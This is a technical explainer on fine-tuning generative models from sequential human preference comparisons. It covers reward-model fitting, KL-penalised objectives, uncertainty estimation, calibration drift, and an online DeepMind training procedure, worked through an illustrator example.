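# Fine-tuning generative models from sequential human preferences: how many comparisons it takes and how early reward errors spread

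## Training toward a goal that is learned from people's choices

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images, molecules or other objects resembling its training examples. Preference fine-tuning trains the model further to make it more likely to produce what people want. People compare pairs of its outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices and scores each output, and an algorithm then adjusts the generative model so that its outputs score higher. For language models, this is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The procedure is sequential when people compare outputs in rounds and, after the first round, the outputs come from a model that earlier choices have already changed.

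Developers use this procedure when they cannot write the goal down. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants funny answers. Nobody has objective criteria for humour, so an ordinary training algorithm has nothing to maximise. According to Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, learning the goal from people's choices is workable because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one.

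Suppose an illustrator is preparing a picture book with an image generator that draws competent, glossy pictures. She wants a loose ink line and uneven washes of colour. She recognises the style when she sees it, but no prompt she writes produces it reliably. She can, however, look at two pictures and click on the one closer to what she has in mind. Each click is a comparison, the unit used to measure the human effort this kind of training requires. Companies already collect similar choices. Midjourney shows several pictures for each prompt, and according to Lambert, such firms use the selections for fine-tuning.

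How useful the method is to the illustrator depends on how many comparisons she must make before the generator draws what she wants. It also depends on what happens if the reward model is wrong at the start, when it has learned from only a few dozen of her choices, because its scores shape the pictures she will see next.

### What a generator samples from

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which had about 32,000 entries in Meta's 2023 LLaMA models. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible answers to a prompt, and each run draws one of them.

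A diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. During training, a fixed process adds more and more Gaussian noise to real images, and a network learns to predict that noise (*Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting*, 2026). At each step of generation, the network computes the centre of a normal distribution, and the program draws the next, slightly cleaner image from that distribution. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applies the same description to models of DNA, RNA, proteins and small molecules.

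Fine-tuning changes the network's numerical weights, which changes the probabilities of its outputs. If the illustrator's generator already draws a loose ink picture one time in ten, fine-tuning can raise that to one time in two. The reference model is the generator before preference training. Ordinary fine-tuning would need new examples in the right style and would repeat the original training on them, whereas preference fine-tuning trains the generator to raise the score.

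Diffusion models are harder to train this way because they have no tractable formula for the probability of a finished picture (*OneReward*, 2025). *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) avoids this problem by treating each denoising step as a separate decision whose probability can be computed exactly.

### From choices to a score

To turn clicks into scores, researchers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for ranking things from paired contests. It gives each output x a reward r(x) and sets the chance that a person prefers A to B at

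P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

If the loose drawing has a reward of 1 and the glossy one a reward of 0, the gap is 1 and the chance that the illustrator picks the loose drawing is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings likewise predicts how often one beats the other.

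To infer scores from choices, the training algorithm adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. It does this by minimising −log P(chosen over rejected), summed over the comparisons. If the reward model gave the loose drawing a 73% chance of being chosen and the illustrator picked it, that comparison adds 0.31 to the loss. If she had picked the glossy one, it would add 1.31, and the algorithm would make a larger adjustment to the scores.

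The formula depends only on differences in reward. Adding 5 to every score for a given prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so comparisons cannot establish whether a picture is good in any absolute sense. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that this does not harm later training, because reward functions that differ only by such a constant lead to the same best generator.

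### Raising the score while staying near the reference model

An algorithm that did nothing but raise the score would push the generator toward whatever single output scored highest. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons against allowing this: the reward model is accurate only on outputs like those it was trained on, and the generator would lose its variety. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty. Write p(x) for the probability of output x under the generator and p₀(x) for its probability under the reference model. Training then maximises

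average of r(x) over the generator's outputs − β × KL(p‖p₀)

where KL(p‖p₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[p(x)/p₀(x)] over the generator's outputs. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they separate. The penalty weight β sets the price of moving away.

This problem has an exact solution:

p(x) = p₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) over all outputs, and makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Solve the formula for r(x), put the result into the objective, and the objective becomes β log Z minus β times the divergence between the generator and the formula's distribution. A divergence is never negative, so the best generator is the one that makes it zero.

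Suppose a generator can draw only two pictures, a glossy one with probability 0.9 and reward 0, and a loose one with probability 0.1 and reward 1. With β = 0.5, exp(r/β) is 1 for the glossy picture and exp(2) = 7.39 for the loose one. Multiplying by the original probabilities gives weights of 0.9 and 0.739, which sum to Z = 1.639, so the new probabilities are 55% glossy and 45% loose. The objective is then about 0.25. It would be 0.10 if the generator were left alone, and −0.15 if it drew the loose picture every time, because the penalty would exceed the reward. The loose picture's new probability would be only 23% with β = 1, and 86% with β = 0.25.

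Z is a sum over every possible text or image, so it can't be computed in practice, and training algorithms instead approach the solution through many small adjustments. Uehara and colleagues derive the same objective and solution for diffusion models. Some methods also penalise distance from a more recent version of the generator. For example, *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) penalises distance from both the original model and the previous round's model.

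### The loop and its three schedules

Together these pieces make a loop of four steps.

1. Generate: draw pairs of outputs from the current generator.
2. Compare: a person picks the better output of each pair.
3. Refit: train the reward model on the comparisons collected so far.
4. Update: adjust the generator to raise the learned reward, less the KL penalty. Then return to step 1.

One pass through this cycle is called a round, and drawing the pairs from the current generator is called on-policy sampling. *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* uses the same cycle, but its feedback is a noisy numerical score for each sample.

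How often the loop turns is a separate choice. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind study, distinguish three schedules:

- Offline training collects all the comparisons first, on outputs of the reference model, then fits the reward model once and trains the generator against it.
- Periodic training works in a few large rounds. In their experiments a round was 400 batches of 64 comparisons, or 25,600. After each round they retrained both models from their starting points on all the labels so far, and the improved generator supplied the next round's outputs.
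- Online training makes a small adjustment to both models after every batch of 64 and carries on from there.

If the illustrator is willing to make 600 clicks, offline training uses them all on pictures from the glossy generator. Periodic training might divide them into three sittings of 200, with a better generator each time, and online training would change the pictures slightly every few minutes. Asghari and colleagues report that shorter rounds improve the result, but every periodic round requires a complete retraining, so they adjusted their models incrementally instead.

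The paper's best algorithm trains online and chooses its comparisons by how uncertain the reward model is. Using a Gemma language model with nine billion parameters, it matched offline training on 200,000 comparisons with fewer than 20,000. A reward model built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro made every choice in place of human raters. The paper also extrapolates a thousandfold gain in data efficiency at one million labels.

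### The first experiments

Christiano, Leike and colleagues introduced the modern form of the loop in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained programs to control simulated robots and play Atari games, using people's comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. On the robotics tasks, training with 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. On Atari, they used 5,500 comparisons, with mixed results. They also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which they had no reward function, with 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

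Christiano and colleagues ran generation, labelling and refitting at the same time, but also tested collecting comparisons only at the beginning of training. In that test, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, because the program's behaviour moved away from the clips that the labels covered. In Pong, some of these programs learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless volleys. The labels in this test were simulated, so human inconsistency cannot explain the failure.

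*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model. Labellers picked the best of four texts rather than the better of two. About 5,000 of these choices were enough to make the model continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, while the main summarisation runs used 60,000. The KL penalty was necessary because, without it, the model optimised for positive sentiment produced strings of repeated adverbs.

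Ziegler and colleagues already retrained the reward model while training the generator. When a generator has moved far from its starting point, its texts differ from those the reward model learned from, and the scores become unreliable on the texts used in training. The team therefore kept collecting labels on the current generator's texts. After the initial fit, they refitted the reward model 19 more times, each time from scratch on all the labels so far. They called this online, though in newer terminology it falls between periodic and online training.

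Collecting labels online helped only on summarization, the harder task. For the two writing styles, labellers preferred the online version 50% and 52% of the time against an offline version with the same 5,000 labels. For summaries, the paper's results table shows the online version winning on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, though the introduction gives 71% for Reddit. Repeating runs with human labels was expensive, and the researchers acknowledged that the online advantage on an automatic measure of summary quality might be largely noise. They also found continuous collection hard to manage because bad labels had often entered the training before anyone noticed. They planned to collect labels in batches in later work, which is close to what is now called periodic training.

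### Early reward errors, noise and bias

An early reward error is a systematic mistake in a reward model fitted in the first rounds, when labels are few. Suppose that in the illustrator's first thirty comparisons, most of the loose drawings happen to show animals and most of the glossy ones show buildings. She picks the loose drawings, and the reward model learns to give high scores to animals. This fits her choices, which were right, but it produces wrong scores for pictures she has not judged, such as a loose drawing of a house. Chaudhari and colleagues call this misgeneralisation and trace it to very little feedback combined with a flexible model that must score everything.

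Random label noise is different because more labels of the same kind average it out. It occurs when the illustrator misclicks, or when two pictures are so close that she would choose differently tomorrow. Real data contains plenty of it. In the 2019 experiments, two labellers picked the same text out of four only 38% of the time for sentiment and 46% for Reddit summaries, where chance would give 25%. Christiano and colleagues allowed for noise by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time.

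Social bias is a preference that raters share, such as a prejudice about a group of people or a liking for flattery and long answers. Collecting more labels from the same people only reproduces it more exactly. A related problem appeared in the summarisation work of Ziegler and colleagues, where a model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, yet labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones on 96% of Reddit posts. The researchers suspected that labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The reward model had learned the labellers' judgement well enough, but it was not the judgement the researchers wanted.

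More labels can correct an early reward error, but only if they cover the outputs that the reward model scores wrongly, and those outputs have to come from the generator it is training. Reversing the two rewards in the earlier example, with β still at 0.5, cuts the loose picture's share of the output from 10% to 1.5%, and the share of random pairs containing at least one loose picture from 19% to 3%. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained their reward model on clips of random play before an Atari program began to learn, to make it less likely that the program would "irreversibly" learn bad behaviour from an untrained reward model.

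## Collecting the first comparisons and fitting a reward model

At the start of a run, the generator is still the reference model, and nobody has judged any of its outputs. The developer has to decide what to ask people, how to turn their first answers into scores, and how much to trust scores based on a few dozen labels.

### Forms of feedback

Developers can ask people questions other than which of two outputs they prefer. For any question, an answer with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits of information, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with both answers equally likely.

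- A good/bad label on one output has two possible answers and carries at most 1 bit.
- A rating from one to five carries at most 2.3 bits.
- A choice between two outputs carries at most 1 bit.
- A choice of the best of four carries at most 2 bits.
- A full ranking of four has 24 possible orders and carries at most 4.6 bits.

Ratings and good/bad labels indicate an absolute level of quality, which comparisons cannot do, but they depend on the person keeping to one standard. The illustrator might give a picture four out of five at the start of a sitting and three at the end, after seeing better ones, yet choose it over the same alternative both times.

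Real answers carry less information than these maximums. If the reward model already predicts with 95% confidence which picture she will choose, her click carries 0.29 bits on average. Mistakes also reduce the information, so someone who clicks on the wrong picture one time in ten supplies at most 0.53 bits per pair. Questions with more possible answers also take longer to answer.

Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, measured how long annotation takes. They trained a classifier to separate positive from negative words, using annotators simulated from crowdsourced word scores, and timed real people answering the same kinds of question. The last column below is the average time people took per answer, in seconds, multiplied by the number of answers needed.

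| Question | Most bits | Seconds per answer | Answers to reach 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1 | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 min |
| Pick the most positive (or negative) of four words and label it | 3 | 6.5 | 468 | 51 min |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 6.9 | 17.3 | 191 | 55 min |

The paper lists 4.3 bits for the ranking, but its own formula, log₂ 5!, gives 6.9. Ranking five words cuts the number of answers by 85% but the time by only 42%, a slightly smaller time saving than picking one word gives. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues cut the time by more than 57% by choosing the question that yields the most information per second, which with their interface was a ranking of ten words. They also found that richer questions have a smaller advantage when annotators are noisier, because a noisy ranking of similar items is partly random.

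When the learning experiment was repeated on landscape photographs, ranking reached 63% accuracy with 84% fewer answers than labelling, but people were timed only on words. A word takes a moment to read, whereas four long responses from a language model take minutes, so a developer should time the actual task before replacing pairwise comparisons with rankings.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, got more training pairs from the same clicks by assuming that preferences are transitive. If a person prefers A to B and B to C, the program adds "A over C" without asking. Comparing each new clip of a simulated robot with the previous one gave an average of 1.39 training pairs per human label, and comparing it with the best clip so far gave 2. The second scheme raised the average reward on locomotion tasks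 by 29% over ordinary pairs. But the derived pairs contain no new information from the person, and they are not independent. If the illustrator misclicks once, the program copies the mistake into every pair it derives from that click.

### Fitting the scores

A reward model usually consists of a large network that turns an output x into a list of numbers, its features φ(x), and a last layer that computes the reward as a weighted sum, r(x) = w·φ(x). The Bradley–Terry model then becomes, as Hwang and colleagues write it, a logistic regression on the difference between two outputs' features:

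P(A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−w·(φ(A) − φ(B)))]

The fitting method described earlier is called maximum likelihood. Each comparison pushes w in the direction φ(chosen) − φ(rejected) with strength 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. A choice the model predicted at 95% therefore pushes with strength 0.05, and one it predicted at 20% with strength 0.8.

Best-of-k choices fit the same scheme. The probability of picking output i is exp(r(i)) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all k outputs. A ranking is a series of such picks, each made from the outputs that remain. Ranking four outputs implies six pairwise comparisons, but training on them as if they were independent overstates the evidence, because the ranking carries at most 4.6 bits and six independent comparisons can carry up to 6.

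With very few labels, maximum likelihood can fail to give a finite weight. If the illustrator picks the loose drawing in all of her first five comparisons, a larger weight on looseness always fits her choices better. Developers avoid this by penalizing large weights, which amounts to assuming in advance that w lies near zero.

### Fisher information and lopsided pairs

Fisher information measures how sharply the likelihood peaks, and so how precisely data can determine a quantity. If p is the Bradley–Terry probability at a reward gap Δ, the second derivative of one comparison's log-likelihood with respect to Δ is −p(1−p), whichever picture the person chooses. The information in a comparison is therefore p(1−p), and after n comparisons the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(n·p(1−p)).

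At a gap of 0, p is 0.5 and the information is 1/4. At a gap of 5, p is 0.9933 and the information is about 1/150. Estimating the larger gap to the same precision therefore takes 150/4, or about 38, times as many comparisons. A standard error of 0.5 takes 16 comparisons at a gap of 0, 20 at a gap of 1, 38 at a gap of 2, 89 at a gap of 3 and about 600 at a gap of 5. Larger gaps take more comparisons because a person choosing between a very good and a very bad picture gives the same answer nearly every time, whether the gap is 4 or 6.

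This matters less if the developer only wants to know which of the two pictures is better, since a few comparisons will settle that. But the size of the reward gap affects training, because the KL-penalised solution multiplies an output's probability by exp(r/β). With β = 0.5, overestimating a reward by 1 makes the output 7.4 times too likely relative to the others.

The most informative pairs of pictures differ clearly, but not so much that the winner is nearly certain. When the reward is w times a feature, a comparison's information about w is p(1−p) times the square of the feature difference, where p is the probability that the first picture is preferred. If w = 1, a difference of 0.1 gives 0.0025, 1 gives 0.20, 2.4 gives 0.44, and 5 gives 0.17.

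### A Laplace approximation with five labels

Epistemic uncertainty is the part of the reward model's uncertainty that more labels would reduce. A predicted choice probability does not show how large it is, because a prediction of 50% may mean that a hundred people have split evenly over similar pairs or that nobody has judged one.

The Laplace approximation estimates this uncertainty from the shape of the likelihood around the best fit. Suppose pictures differ in one feature, looseness, which is 0 for a glossy picture and 1 for a loose one. The reward is w times looseness. The illustrator compares a loose picture with a glossy one five times and picks the loose one four times. Before seeing any labels, the developer assumes w follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.

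1. Find the best w. Up to a constant, the log of the posterior probability is 4 log p + log(1 − p) − w²/8. Its slope, 4 − 5p − w/4, is zero at w = 1.08, where p = 0.75.
2. Measure the curvature there. It is 5p(1−p) + 1/4, or 0.95 from the labels and 0.25 from the prior assumption, 1.20 in all.
3. Invert it. The variance of w is 1/1.20 = 0.84, so the standard deviation is 0.91.

The estimate is w = 1.08 ± 0.91. If w is within one standard deviation of the best fit, the chance that she prefers a loose picture to a glossy one is between 54% and 88%. For a picture with a looseness of 3, more extreme than any she has judged, the reward gap is 3.2 ± 2.7. The predicted chance that she will choose it is 96% using the best fit alone, but about 84% when averaged over the uncertainty in w.

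Suppose we add a second feature, for animals, and all five pairs are like the earlier example, in which the loose pictures happened to show animals and the glossy ones buildings. The labels then constrain only the sum of the two weights. The best fit divides the credit equally, so the reward model gives a loose house the same score as a glossy animal. This error is visible in the Laplace variance, which puts the estimated gap between those two pictures at 0 ± 2.8, as wide as before the first click.

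Real reward models have too many weights for the full calculation, since the curvature becomes a matrix with a row and a column for each weight. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) applied it only to the last layer, about 512 weights on top of a small language model, Pythia-70M. They used the uncertainty to choose comparisons, simulating the rater with another reward model. After 1,400 comparisons, their best setting predicted 59.7% of held-out choices, compared with 56.1% for random selection. All five settings beat random selection, but the averages come from three runs with 500 test prompts, and the sampling error in a single run is about two percentage points.

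A last-layer approximation also treats the features as fixed. If the network underneath represents loose lines and animals with the same feature, the calculation includes uncertainty about only one weight, and its estimates will be confident where no confidence is justified.

### Bootstrap ensembles

A bootstrap ensemble estimates uncertainty by training several reward models instead of using calculus. The developer creates a dataset for each model by sampling from the labeled comparisons with replacement until it is as large as the original. Some comparisons appear more than once, and about 37% (in a large dataset) do not appear at all. The developer then trains a separate reward model on each dataset and uses the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty.

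About a third of the datasets resampled from the illustrator's five labels contain no vote for the glossy picture, and training a model on one of these datasets gives an estimate of 2.1 for w. When three of the five votes are for the loose picture, the estimate is 0.3. Over all possible resamples, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.77, fairly close to the 0.91 from the Laplace approximation.

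Resampling fails in the animal example, however, because every resampled dataset still pairs loose animals with glossy buildings. Every linear model trained with the same penalty divides the credit equally, so all the models produce the same tie, even though no label supports it. Ensembles of neural networks can do better because each network starts from different random weights and may learn a different explanation of the same labels. They also take more compute. Asghari and colleagues used a 100-member ensemble with their nine-billion-parameter model, but many studies use only five members.

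Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, tested how well disagreement within an ensemble predicts errors. They trained five preference models on separate parts of a public dataset of language-model answers, labeled by an AI model. On held-out comparisons, the ensemble was right 92.0% of the time in the tenth with the least disagreement and 59.4% of the time in the tenth with the most. Disagreement is therefore a useful but incomplete warning, and the researchers acknowledge that the models may agree on an incorrect preference.

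### Updating the uncertainty after every click

A Laplace approximation or an ensemble normally needs refitting as labels arrive. Sequential Bayesian filtering instead updates its estimate of the weights and their uncertainty after each answer. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) call their version Preference EKF, after the extended Kalman filter, a standard tool in robotics.

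In the illustrator's example, the filter starts with a variance of 4 and w = 0, so it predicts a 50% chance that she will pick the loose picture. Near w = 0, this prediction rises by 0.25 for each unit of w. She picks the loose picture, so the prediction error is 0.5. With the noise variance set to p(1−p), the filter multiplies this error by a gain of 2. This moves w to 1.0, and the variance halves to 2. If she picks the loose picture again, w rises only to 1.39, because the filter already predicted that this choice was more likely. If she picks the glossy one, w falls to −0.05.

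A neural network has too many weights for this as well, so Zhou and Biyik first train the network briefly on a small warm-up set of comparisons. They then find the 200 directions in which the weights moved most and run the filter only along those. The uncertainty fits in a 200-by-200 table, and the developer can draw as many plausible reward models from it as needed.

On 12 simulated control tasks with 60 comparisons each, the method predicted held-out choices as well as or better than ensembles, Laplace approximations and two other techniques, and ran about five times faster than a five-member ensemble. A formula generated the labels, and the main networks had only two layers of 64 units. When crowds labeled the comparisons instead, none of the methods predicted well, which the researchers attribute to differences in taste that a single bell-shaped distribution cannot represent. They leave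 open whether the approach works for reward models the size of modern language models.

The filter is fast because it never revisits old labels, but this is a drawback in a sequential procedure. Each update relies on a linear approximation around the current estimate. The early estimates are the worst, and the filter does not redo the updates based on them once the estimates improve. Directions learned from an unrepresentative warm-up set could also leave out one needed for a later correction. Zhou and Biyik tested random directions as an alternative, and a large enough number of these matched or beat the learned ones.

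### Calibration

When a calibrated reward model predicts choices with 70% confidence, about 70% of those predictions are correct. To check calibration, a developer sorts held-out comparisons into bins by predicted probability and compares the average prediction in each bin with the observed frequency. A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against average prediction, and a perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal. The expected calibration error is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of comparisons in each bin. If a model predicts 100 choices with 60% confidence and gets 58 right, then predicts another 100 with 90% confidence and gets 75 right, the error is (0.02 + 0.15)/2 = 0.085.

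A model that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated on pairs shown in random order, so a low calibration error does not make a model useful. Researchers therefore often report the Brier score too, which is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome and penalises predictions that stay near 50%. In a test on a simulated walking robot, Zhou and Biyik's filter had the lowest calibration error of five methods, but an actively trained ensemble had a better Brier score.

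Calibration also depends on which outputs it is measured on. Suppose the reference model draws glossy buildings 89% of the time, loose pictures 10% and glossy animals 1%. The illustrator's true reward is 1 for loose pictures and 0 for everything else. The reward model matches it except that it gives glossy animals a 3. Among random pairs from the reference model, only 2% compare a glossy animal with something else, or about four in a test set of 200. The calibration error is therefore only 0.01, which makes the reward model look excellent.

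Training the generator to the exact KL-penalised optimum with β = 0.5 raises the share of glossy animals to 71%. Loose pictures end up at 13%, but would have reached 45% with a correct reward model. After training, 41% of random pairs contain one glossy animal and one other picture. The reward model predicts that she will choose the animal over a building 95% of the time, but she is indifferent between them. It predicts that she will choose the animal over a loose picture 88% of the time, but she does so 27% of the time. Its calibration error is now 0.22, although none of its scores have changed.

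Formenti and colleagues' experiments show a milder sign of the same dependence. Their ensemble disagreed with the AI rater on 24.3% of held-out comparisons from the dataset and on 34.3% of comparisons between fresh answers from small language models. Other factors may explain part of the increase, since two answers from similar models are often close in quality and the researchers labelled the two sets differently. Even so, a developer who checks calibration only once, before training, checks it on outputs that become rarer as training proceeds.

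### One score or a probability for every pair

The reward models so far give each output a single score. A general preference model instead takes two outputs and predicts the choice without scoring either one, which lets it represent preferences that go in circles. Suppose three art directors rank pictures A, B and C. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and another C, A, B. Each director's ranking is consistent, yet two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. However many labels we collect, the best a scalar reward can do is score all three equally and predict 50% for every pair, when the true figure is 67%.

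An unrestricted pairwise model needs more labels than a scalar model. Formenti and colleagues analyze a case with K outputs and n labels per pair, assuming that each output has a true score and that the probability of choosing one output over another is 1/2 plus the difference in their scores. The pairwise model estimates each probability from that pair's n labels alone, while the scalar model estimates each output's score from its comparisons with all K − 1 others, so labels on other pairs help too. Their bound on the largest error is greater for the pairwise model by a factor of order √K.

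With 20 outputs and ten labels on each of the 190 pairs, the standard error of an estimated probability near one half is 0.16 for the pairwise model and 0.05 for the scalar one. This comparison favours the scalar model because it assumes that the true preferences contain no cycles. It also overstates how imprecise a neural pairwise model would be, since such a model shares features between pairs and so pools some information.

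A scalar model is usually the better choice for a first reward model fitted to a few hundred comparisons. It has much lower variance than a pairwise model, and a single person with a settled taste, like the illustrator, probably has few cycles in their preferences. The case for a pairwise model gets stronger with more labels and a greater variety of people supplying them.

### Starting before there are labels

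A developer can also begin with preferences that other people have already expressed. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, call this preference-model pretraining. They took language models of up to 52 billion parameters and trained them on millions of pairs from public sites: answers on Stack Exchange, comments on Reddit, and Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected vandalism. They then trained the models on the small dataset they cared about. When that dataset had 500 pairs, the extra stage clearly improved accuracy in models above about one billion parameters but did not appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the benefit was smaller.

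This pretraining also teaches the model the tastes of the people who voted on those sites. Askell and colleagues found that pretraining on the rankings worked less well than a cruder task, in which the model learned to tell whether a text was correctly tagged as good or bad. The cruder version gained about five percentage points at 500 pairs and two at 5,000. They suspect that pretraining on rankings teaches the model a fixed order of merit, part of which it has to unlearn when the new task ranks things differently.

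Borrowing a finished reward model goes a step further. One example is PairRM, which was trained on a large public collection of preferences and which Cercola and colleagues used as their simulated rater. A borrowed model gives useful scores from the first comparison, but it carries over its raters' tastes and any mistakes in its training, and it may not be accurate on the new generator's outputs.

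The more confidence a developer places in a borrowed reward model, the more comparisons it takes to override that model's preferences. Suppose a borrowed image reward model favours glossy pictures, so the weight on looseness starts at −2 instead of 0, but the illustrator picks the loose picture four times out of five. If the developer gives the borrowed weight a standard deviation of 1, the estimate becomes positive after about seven comparisons. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it takes about 27. Until then, every round of training pushes the generator toward the glossy pictures she is trying to get rid of.

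## Running the loop on a language model

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a procedure that combines all these components and ran it on the nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, which had learned from example answers but not from preferences. The prompts came from an internal Google collection and covered writing, coding, summarisation, maths and other tasks. The researchers used 200,000 prompts for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and 1,000 for the final evaluation. Each training prompt got one comparison, so the 200,000 comparisons made 3,125 batches of 64.

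The simulated rater is built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and was trained on real human choices. It scores both answers, uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the scores into a probability of choosing each one, and picks one at random according to those probabilities.

The generator draws each token from the five most probable ones so that the answers in a comparison differ. During evaluation, it always takes the most probable token. The win rate is the average probability that the simulated rater prefers the trained generator's answer to the starting generator's, so 50% means no improvement.

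### Four algorithms

All four algorithms build their reward model on the same Gemma network and have roughly the same number of parameters.

| | Offline | Periodic | Online | Information-directed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator that writes the answers | the starting one | the one from the last period | the current one | the current one |
| Pair sent to the rater | two random answers | two random answers | two random answers out of 16 | the pair out of 16 with the most uncertain prediction |
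| Reward model | one fit to all labels | a new fit every 400 batches | adjusted after every batch | adjusted after every batch |
| Positive constant in the generator's update | no | no | yes | yes |

The two online algorithms also get more generator training out of each label. After each batch of 64 labels, each algorithm adjusts the reward model and uses it to score all 16 answers to each prompt. It then trains the generator on four ordered pairs per prompt: the labelled pair in both orders, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in both orders. Next it generates 16 answers to each of 64 fresh prompts, picks four more ordered pairs per prompt by score, and updates the generator again without any new labels. A batch of 64 labels therefore supports 512 ordered training pairs, compared with 128 in offline training.

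### The generator's update

Write Y and Y′ for two answers to the same prompt, p for the reward model's predicted chance that Y beats Y′, and π(Y) for the probability that the generator gives to Y. For each ordered pair, the algorithm moves the generator's weights in the direction

(p − ½) × ∇ log π(Y) − β × ∇ KL(π_anchor‖π)

where ∇ marks the direction in which a small change of the weights raises a quantity fastest. The first term is a version of REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes an output more or less likely in proportion to a signal. If the reward model gives Y a 73% chance of winning, the signal is +0.23 and Y becomes more likely. The same pair in reverse order gives Y′ a signal of −0.23. A pair that the reward model considers even has no effect.

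The signal always lies between −½ and ½, so a single extreme score can't dominate an update. A reward gap of 5 gives a signal of 0.493 and a gap of 50 gives just under 0.5, whereas with raw rewards the larger gap would count ten times as much. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a technical report on Nvidia's reasoning models, lists noisy or outlying rewards as a cause of unstable training when rewards have no upper limit.

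The second term is a KL penalty, estimated on the tokens of Y, but it doesn't tie the generator to the reference model. The anchor is a moving average of the generator's own past weights. After each update, the algorithm sets

anchor ← η × anchor + (1 − η) × current weights

for some η between 0 and 1. If η were 0.99, the starting weights would make up 37% of the anchor after 100 updates and less than 1% after 500. The standard objective charges the generator for its total distance from the reference model, but this one charges mainly for recent change. The generator can end up far from where it began, provided it moves slowly. That helps when the reward model is right. When the reward model has been wrong since the early batches, no fixed point pulls the generator back.

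### Tanking and the affirmative nudge

Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online algorithms "tank", meaning that the win rate climbs for some number of batches and then falls. A developer can return to a copy of the generator saved before the fall, or lower the learning rate to delay it. In their experiments, both remedies gave worse results than adding a small positive constant ε to every signal, so that it becomes p − ½ + ε. They call this an affirmative nudge. With an ε of 0.05, for example, signals of +0.23 and −0.23 would become +0.28 and −0.18. The nudge strengthens the push toward the preferred answer, weakens the push away from the other, and makes both answers slightly more likely when the pair is evenly matched. With it, training did not tank, even at the full learning rate.

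The researchers show that the nudge worked in this set-up but do not explain why, and basic theory suggests it should do nothing. When answers come from the generator itself, the average of ∇ log π(Y) is

Σ π(Y) × ∇ log π(Y) = Σ ∇π(Y) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to one. Adding a constant to the signal then changes the noise in the updates but not their average direction.

The average is no longer zero when the answers come from a different distribution. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, show that the constant then has the same effect as adding some ordinary supervised training on the sampled answers. It pulls the generator toward answers like those in the data and away from unsampled answers, where reward estimates are least reliable. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) contains the same result and a warning that gaining stability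 this way may reduce performance. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports experiments on school maths problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, in which a shift of 0.1 worked when the training answers came from older versions of the generator.

DeepMind's answers come from the current generator but do not follow its full distribution, because the sampler picks each token from only the five most likely, and many of the training pairs are the extremes of 16 answers. Suppose the five most likely first words of an answer have a combined probability of 90%. The sampler never draws the other words, so they get no signal of their own, and the positive and negative signals from the two orders of a pair cancel out for them. Adding ε breaks this balance and moves probability from the unseen words to the five. It may therefore work by keeping probability from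 shifting to text that the rater never sees. Running the algorithm with and without the five-token limit, and with and without ε, would test this conjecture.

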